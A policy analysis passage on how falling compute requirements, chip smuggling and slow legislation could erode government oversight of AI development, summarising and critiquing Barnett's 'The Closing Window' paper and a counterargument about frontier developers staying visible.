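Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low end is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that it halved about every eight months.

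If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a developer two years from now could match the example run's result with a ninth of the computation. Over the same 90 days, that would take about 3,600 H100s and 5 megawatts instead of 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. The tenfold rate used below is illustrative and lies between the two estimates.

| Yearly fall | H100s needed after two years | Power after two years | Time until the result needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
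|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | About 3,600 | 5 MW | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Tenfold | About 320 | 0.45 MW | 1 year | A little over 3 years |
| Sixtyfold | About 9 | 13 kW | About 7 months | Just under 2 years |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because it implies that by the end of 2028 a developer could match a model near today's frontier with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Very fast improvement on one set of tests, or over one short period, may not continue for two years or extend to everything a model can do.

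Even the threefold rate may not apply to small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most past efficiency gains appear only in large-scale training, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If so, a firm with a few hundred chips would catch up later than the table suggests.

Even a threefold fall each year would, within a few years, shrink the site to a size that officials could easily overlook. It would also make chips that have already been smuggled more useful. CBS News cites an Epoch AI estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as an H100, the lower number could support nine of the example runs at once today, and about 80 runs with the same result in two years.

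Slow legislation adds to the problem. Under the committee version of the Chip Security Act, stronger tracking mechanisms might not be mandatory until about the end of 2030. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, then after four years, matching the example run would take only about 400 H100s and just over half a megawatt.

Lawmakers can lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but a lower threshold covers more companies. If the rule covered ten times as many clusters, the monthly visits described above would need about 1,600 inspectors instead of 160. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Under Secretary raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so the law could gradually stop covering models as capable as those it was written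 for.

### The "Closing Window" argument

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats falling compute needs as one of 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. In the paper, Barnett assumes a system much like the one in the earlier sections, with a compute limit, monitored data centers and international checks, then examines which developments would make that system fail and how easily governments could reverse them.

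| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Too many untracked chips; chip production that officials can't track | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
| Compute thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need much less computation | Training spread over many sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or lets one operate on its own | | |
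| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; war or shifting alliances | Lobbying by AI companies; states refuse inspections; weak deterrence |

Several of these problems can make others worse. Untracked chips, for example, are a bigger problem if better algorithms let their owners train stronger models on them.

The argument depends heavily on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government can therefore concentrate on large clusters until someone trains a dangerous model, but after that it has to worry about every small cluster that could run a copy. A deletion order wouldn't be enough, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines.

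Barnett cites smuggling and the growing number of chips in smaller countries as evidence that the window is closing. Leading companies and small groups keep publishing better methods for training across separate sites. Companies are also trying to automate AI research, which could speed up algorithmic progress.

These trends are real, but the paper doesn't show how close any of them is to a point of no return. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and argues that governments should therefore act early. That argument is reasonable for cheap measures with other uses, such as better chip records, but weaker for expensive or intrusive ones, because the deadline could also be far off.

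The first recommendation is to find out where existing chips are and do more to stop smuggling. New chips should have location checks that owners can't switch off. Governments should also keep chip production concentrated by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment, and pay for research on ways to distinguish training from inference. Developers should have to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and chip holdings. The United States and China should begin sharing information, such as the locations of their major data centers.

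Barnett describes the burden of these measures today as relatively small. That seems right for reporting and research, but foreign buyers may strongly object to chips that must verify their location to work. Another recommendation is to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies instead. Officials would have fewer sites to watch, but this would also strengthen some of the companies whose political influence the paper lists as a danger.

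### Why the leading developers may stay visible

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that falling compute needs don't necessarily make the leading developers harder to find, because those developers also use better algorithms and spend the savings on more capable models. More efficient training lets small developers reach older capabilities, but it also improves what the largest developers can do, so the largest will usually discover new capabilities first.

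If the compute used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, a leading run in two years will take about 1.6×10^27 FLOP. Completing it in 90 days would require about 220,000 B200-class chips and 450 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. A government that watched only a few companies could learn what their new models can do long before a firm with a few hundred chips could copy them. The government could use that time to fix software vulnerabilities or tighten controls on dangerous biological materials.

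This is a good reason to keep watching the largest clusters even if small ones become impossible to police. It is less reassuring about dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous even after the leading companies have better models. The delay helps only if defenders use it and can defend against the danger.

A successful compute limit would also weaken the argument, because it would stop lawful training runs from growing. Suppose governments held every developer to 10^26 FLOP while the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year. The largest companies could still improve their models through better algorithms, but they could no longer stay ahead by using more computation. After two years, a hidden cluster of 3,600 H100s could match a model that had needed the full 10^26 FLOP when the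 limit began, and a cluster of 32,000 could match the best lawful model at that time.

Progress might slow under a compute limit if the best new methods can be discovered only through very large experiments. If progress didn't slow, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well. Barnett expects governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.
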